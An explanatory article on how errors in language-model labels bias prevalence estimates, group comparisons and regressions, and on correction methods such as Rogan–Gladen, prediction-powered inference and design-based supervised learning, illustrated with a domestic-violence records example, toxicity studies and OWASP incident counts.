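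The model is right in 96.7% of cells, but the table shows a prevalence of 7.35% when the true figure is 5%. Only 61% of the flagged records are real cases. False alarms outnumber missed cases because there are 19 times as many non-cases as real cases.

Statisticians call this misclassification bias, and adding more records doesn't reduce it. The usual 95% confidence interval around 7.35% runs from 6.8% to 7.9%, which looks precise but excludes the true value.

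The direction of the bias depends on prevalence. If half of the records described domestic violence, the same model would report only 46.5%. At a prevalence of about 23%, the two kinds of error would cancel out.

### Differences between groups

If the model makes errors at the same rates in every group, the measured differences between groups shrink. A second agency with a true prevalence of 8% would have a measured prevalence of 9.96%, and the gap between the two agencies would be 2.6 percentage points instead of 3. The true gap is multiplied by the share of cases found minus the share of non-cases wrongly flagged, here 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87.

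Error rates that vary between groups can do more damage. In the next table, offices A and B have the same true prevalence but seem to differ a lot, while C and D have different true prevalences but seem the same.

| Office | True prevalence | Cases found | Non-cases flagged | Prevalence in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 1% | 5.45% |
| B | 5% | 90% | 5% | 9.25% |
| C | 5% | 90% | 3% | 7.35% |
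| D | 8% | 80% | 1% | 7.32% |

Writing style could easily cause such a gap. If caseworkers in office B list every risk they have ruled out ("no domestic violence, no firearms"), a model that sometimes misses a negation has more chances to make errors there. Age can matter too, as in the Sydney hospital study, where recall was 88% for the younger group and 54% for the older. If 17% of each group really injected drugs, the table would show about 15% for the younger group and 9% for the older.

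Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, traced a false trend in language models' toxicity labels to the word "you". They compared the models' labels with crowdworkers' labels on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments without a "you" or similar word, and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowdworker flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku rated "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

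Replies deep in a thread address another person more often than opening comments do. Toxicity therefore rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies in Haiku's labels, but it fell by 0.12 in the crowdworkers' labels. When the researchers replaced "you" with third-person words in a sample of the threads, about two thirds of the distortion disappeared.

Agreement scores didn't reveal the problem. When Haiku and the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B each flagged as many comments as the crowdworkers, Haiku had the higher kappa (0.31 against 0.26), but only Gemma's labels showed toxicity falling. Yue and Vance also prove that even a model with a kappa of 0.9 could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

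A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one or more explanatory variables. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), if a language model supplies the outcome, the estimates are unbiased only if the model's errors average to zero for every combination of values of the explanatory variables. Different language models make different errors, so a project that switches models in 2026 may find a jump in the outcome that year when none occurred.

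### Errors in an explanatory variable

The extracted field may also be the explanatory variable. Suppose 40% of families with domestic violence come back to the agency within a year, compared with 20% of other families. The 735 flagged records include families from both groups, so their return rate is 32%, compared with 20% among unflagged records. The apparent difference is 12 points instead of 20.

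Random errors usually weaken an association, while systematic errors can shift it in either direction, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains. For example, families who return have longer files, and if the model finds more domestic violence in long files, the association between domestic violence and return may look stronger than it is. Random errors can also distort a regression with several explanatory variables. If the model misses some domestic violence, the regression may attribute part of its effect to a related variable, such as a parent's drinking.

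### Correcting a count with known error rates

If an agency knows how often the model errs, it can work backwards from the number of flagged records. Let *θ* be the true prevalence, *R* the share of cases the model finds and *F* the share of non-cases it wrongly flags. The flagged share *p* is then

*p* = *Rθ* + *F*(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

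*θ* = (*p* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

In the example, this is (0.0735 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.05, the true prevalence.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula requires a model that does better than guessing (*R* greater than *F*). The formula also needs precise error rates. If the agency checks 200 non-cases and finds 6 false alarms, the 95% interval for *F* is about 1.4% to 6.4%, which puts the corrected prevalence between 1.1% and 6.7%. If the estimate of *F* is above 7.35%, the corrected prevalence is negative.

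The error rates must also apply to the records being counted. Offices A and B have an average false-alarm rate of 3%. If the agency corrects both counts with that average, A's rate falls to 2.8% and B's to 7.2%, so the false gap between them grows from 3.8 points to 4.4. Correction also enlarged the false trend in the news comments. Haiku flagged about 65% of toxic comments and 19% of the others, so the correction divided the trend by the difference, 0.46, and more than doubled it, to 2.02 points per level. To compare offices, an agency has to measure the error rates in each one.

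### Correcting a count with a random sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more direct approach. People label a random sample of *n* records, and the model labels those as well as the other *N*. The estimate is

average model answer on the *N* records − average of (model answer − human answer) on the *n* records.

Suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 records. In a typical sample, they find domestic violence in 5% of the records and the model finds it in 7.35%, a difference of 2.35 percentage points. The model also finds it in 7.35% of the remaining records, and subtracting the difference gives an estimate of 5%.

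The method makes no assumption about how the model errs. It does assume that the labelled records come from the same population as the rest, that the human labels are right, and that nobody used the labelled records to develop the model or its prompt. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(*σ*²₁/*n* + *σ*²₂/*N*)

where *σ*²₁ is the variance of the differences between model and human, and *σ*²₂ is the variance of the model's answers. The first term usually dominates because *n* is much smaller than *N*.

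A less accurate model can make this interval wider than the one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's answers a weight, *λ*, that depends on how useful they are:

average human answer + *λ* × (average model answer on the *N* records − average model answer on the *n* records)

With *λ* = 1 this is the original method, and with *λ* = 0 the model's answers have no influence. The next table applies the formulas to the example.

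| Method | Typical estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, uncorrected | 7.35% | ±0.51 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the 1,000 labels | 5% | ±1.42 points |
| The 1,000 human labels alone | 5% | ±1.35 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% | ±1.25 points |
| The same with the best weight (*λ* = 0.55) | 5% | ±0.98 points |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest margin of error, but it is the only one that is wrong. Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse than using the labelled sample alone, so it makes little sense for an agency that already has a random labelled sample. It is more useful when the error rates come from a sample with extra positive cases, which can't be used to estimate prevalence directly.

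With the best weight, 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,900 without the model. The gain depends on the correlation *ρ* between the model's answers and the human ones, because the variance is that of the human labels alone multiplied by

1 − *ρ*² × *N* / (*n* + *N*).

Here the correlation *ρ* is 0.73. If it were 0.3, the variance would fall by only 8%, and an estimate from the human sample alone would be nearly as precise. The gain is also small if people have already labelled most of the records.

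*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared prediction-powered inference with an older correction in simulations. The intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true value as often as they should, but the older method's did so only under very strong assumptions. A project can keep the model's probability for each answer instead of just "yes" or "no". *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that this choice can affect how much precision the model adds.

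### Correcting a regression

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning (DSL), which applies a similar correction to regressions. Researchers must set in advance the probability *π* that a person will label each record. This probability can differ between records, so they can sample a larger share of records from a small office, but it must be above zero for every record.

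They then train a statistical model to predict the human label from the language model's answer and anything else they know about the record. To avoid overfitting, they split the records into groups and predict each group's labels using only human labels from the others. If *g* is the prediction and *Y* the human label, the record's corrected value is

*g* + (*Y* − *g*) / *π* if a person labelled it, and *g* if not.

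For example, ten similar records might all have a prediction of 0.6 although none describes domestic violence. With *π* = 0.1, people will label one of the ten on average. That record gets a value of 0.6 + (0 − 0.6) / 0.1 = −5.4, and the other nine keep 0.6. The ten values add up to 0, which is the correct total. The researchers then use these values as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common certain labels were in real datasets, using the older language model Flan-UL2 and 100 human labels. On misinformation, the language model was 77.6% accurate and its estimates were off by 9 points. DSL removed the bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity,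 where the language model was only 56.6% accurate, DSL's typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

An uncorrected estimate can be closer to the truth than a corrected one. On emotions, the typical error was 2.9 points for the language model alone and 3.2 for DSL. But the language model's intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time, and without human labels, a researcher couldn't know the bias was small.

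The original DSL method corrects errors in the outcome, not in an explanatory variable, and all the records have to be available when sampling starts. Its guarantees hold only for large enough samples. Yue and Vance simulated studies with various models and datasets. DSL's 95% intervals contained the true value 79% of the time in its worst case, and PPI++'s did so 55% of the time in its worst case. Both methods sampled comments uniformly, so they rarely drew the few comments that most influenced some of the trends. Yue and Vance's own method samples such comments more often, and its intervals were about three quarters as wide as DSL's.

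### How often model-made labels lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested how often model-made labels change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, such as classifying sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, first with the human labels and then with every set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with the human labels.

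| Source of labels | Found a false difference | Missed a real one | Reversed a real one | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels produced false differences three times as often as random labels did, so its errors can't have been purely random. More accurate labels generally had a lower risk, but on one task some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still had a risk of 50%. Passing the alt-test didn't guarantee a low risk either.

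The researchers use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion through the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intends it. It is easy to do on purpose, since at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. The share was still 70% when the researchers allowed only the seven best models. A project can guard against this by fixing its model and prompt before seeing any results and by reporting every combination it tried.

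In the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, the researcher Dallas Card accepts that changing the model or prompt can alter a result considerably, but questions the error rates. The human labels may be wrong, and a good model might be more reliable than the crowdworkers or students who made some of them. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts into groups automatically, for example by whether they contained a certain word. Such a word can influence the model's label directly, which makes false differences more likely than in a well-designed study. Card also argues that hardly any two groups are exactly alike, so many of the "false" differences may be real but too small for the human labels to detect.

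Another result from Baumann and colleagues supports some of this caution. When they used only 1,000 of the human labels and no model, the risk of a wrong conclusion was still about 20%. Those labels came from the study's reference set, so by its standard they contained no errors. The wrong conclusions came from having fewer texts, which can push a result across the significance threshold. The models they tested are also old now.

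### Whether the corrections help in practice

Using only the 1,000 human labels led, on average, to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used a model. DSL and a related method, confidence-driven inference, greatly reduced the number of false differences, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels. Card is surprised that DSL did slightly worse than the human labels alone, since in theory it should tend to do better, and wonders whether a few cases distort the average. Card also cites a study by Yang, Xu and colleagues, which found that DSL usually needs 800 to 1,000 human labels before it becomes worthwhile.

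*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) reports more encouraging results, using confidence-driven inference, in which people label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong. On five tasks with 500 human labels each, the method gave estimates as precise as those from 30% to 319% more human labels. When texts were sampled without regard to the model's confidence, the equivalent change ranged from 17% fewer labels to 61% more. Confidence intervals based only on the model's labels contained the true value between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the task.

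*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reanalysed data from published political-science studies. With DSL, the estimates closely followed those from the full set of human labels, whichever model produced the machine labels. However, the confidence intervals became about as narrow as those from the full set only when people had labelled around half of the texts. A project that could label every text by hand wouldn't need a model, so a fairer comparison is with an analysis that uses the same number of human labels and no model. The evidence on that comparison is mixed.

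A project can calculate both intervals from its own labelled sample. If the correction barely narrows the interval, an estimate from the human labels alone is easier to explain.

### Corrected counts of AI security incidents

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, applied a correction to counts of AI incidents. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a ranked list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson lead that project and wanted to compare the experts' ranking with recorded incidents. They used language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories. Of these, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from a database of wider harms from AI, such as deepfakes.

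A simple correction for a category's count is

corrected count = number of labelled incidents × precision / recall.

Multiplying a count by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the missed cases. In the domestic-violence example, 735 × 0.612 / 0.90 is 500. Lambros and Wilson used a Bayesian model that combines precision and recall and accounts for the uncertainty in both. Precision ranged across categories from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a system's instructions, to 13% for weaknesses in how applications store and search text as numbers. After the correction, most categories could plausibly occupy ten or more places in the ranking.

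These wide ranges are appropriate because the correction is based on weak measurements. One of the project's authors labelled all 1,200 reference incidents alone and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them. No second annotator labelled the incidents, so it is unknown whether another expert would have made the same decisions.

The 342 wider harms are a bigger problem because nobody measured the models' precision on them, so the correction starts from an assumed average of 50%. Nobody measured recall for 16 of the 20 categories either, and the assumed average is about 1%. By the simple formula, a recall of 1% multiplies a count by 100. Misinformation came second in the incident ranking but thirteenth in the experts' ranking, and many of its incidents are among these wider harms.

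The classifier behind the counts also never labelled an incident "out of scope", although about 38% of the reference incidents belonged in none of the categories. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that this inflates some counts. (Elsewhere, they report that the models' consensus put 2,394 incidents out of scope.) They argue that the ranking of the categories is sound because it correlated at 0.918 with the ranking in the reference labels. But those labels come from the same single reviewer, so the comparison can't reveal that person's mistakes.

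The paper also says that categories with low precision get large upward corrections. Correcting for low precision should lower a count, and only correcting for low recall can raise it.

Correcting the counts cannot settle what the categories mean. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits the categories for misinformation, weaponised use of AI, and attacks through images or video. Unless the codebook has a rule for choosing among them, the count for each category depends on which one the annotator prefers.

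### Why a corrected average doesn't correct a record

After the Rogan–Gladen correction, the agency in the first example can report that about 5% of its families have experienced domestic violence. Its table still wrongly flags 285 families and misses 50 others. The formula can't identify which families these are because it uses only totals, which would be the same if the errors were in different records.

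Changing individual cells to match the corrected total would make the table worse. The agency would have to remove 235 flags to get from 735 flagged records to 500. If it picked them at random, about 144 would be real cases, and the list would miss about 194 families instead of 50.

The other methods don't correct individual records either. Prediction-powered inference adjusts an average without changing any record. DSL gives each record a new value, but −5.4 has no meaning for a single family, and Egami and colleagues say their method isn't for projects that need to classify individual documents.

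A caseworker deciding whether to visit a family therefore has to read the file. If people reviewed all 735 flagged records without error, they would remove every false alarm, but the 50 missed cases would still be missing. The reviewed table would contain 450 cases, so the count would now be 10% too low.
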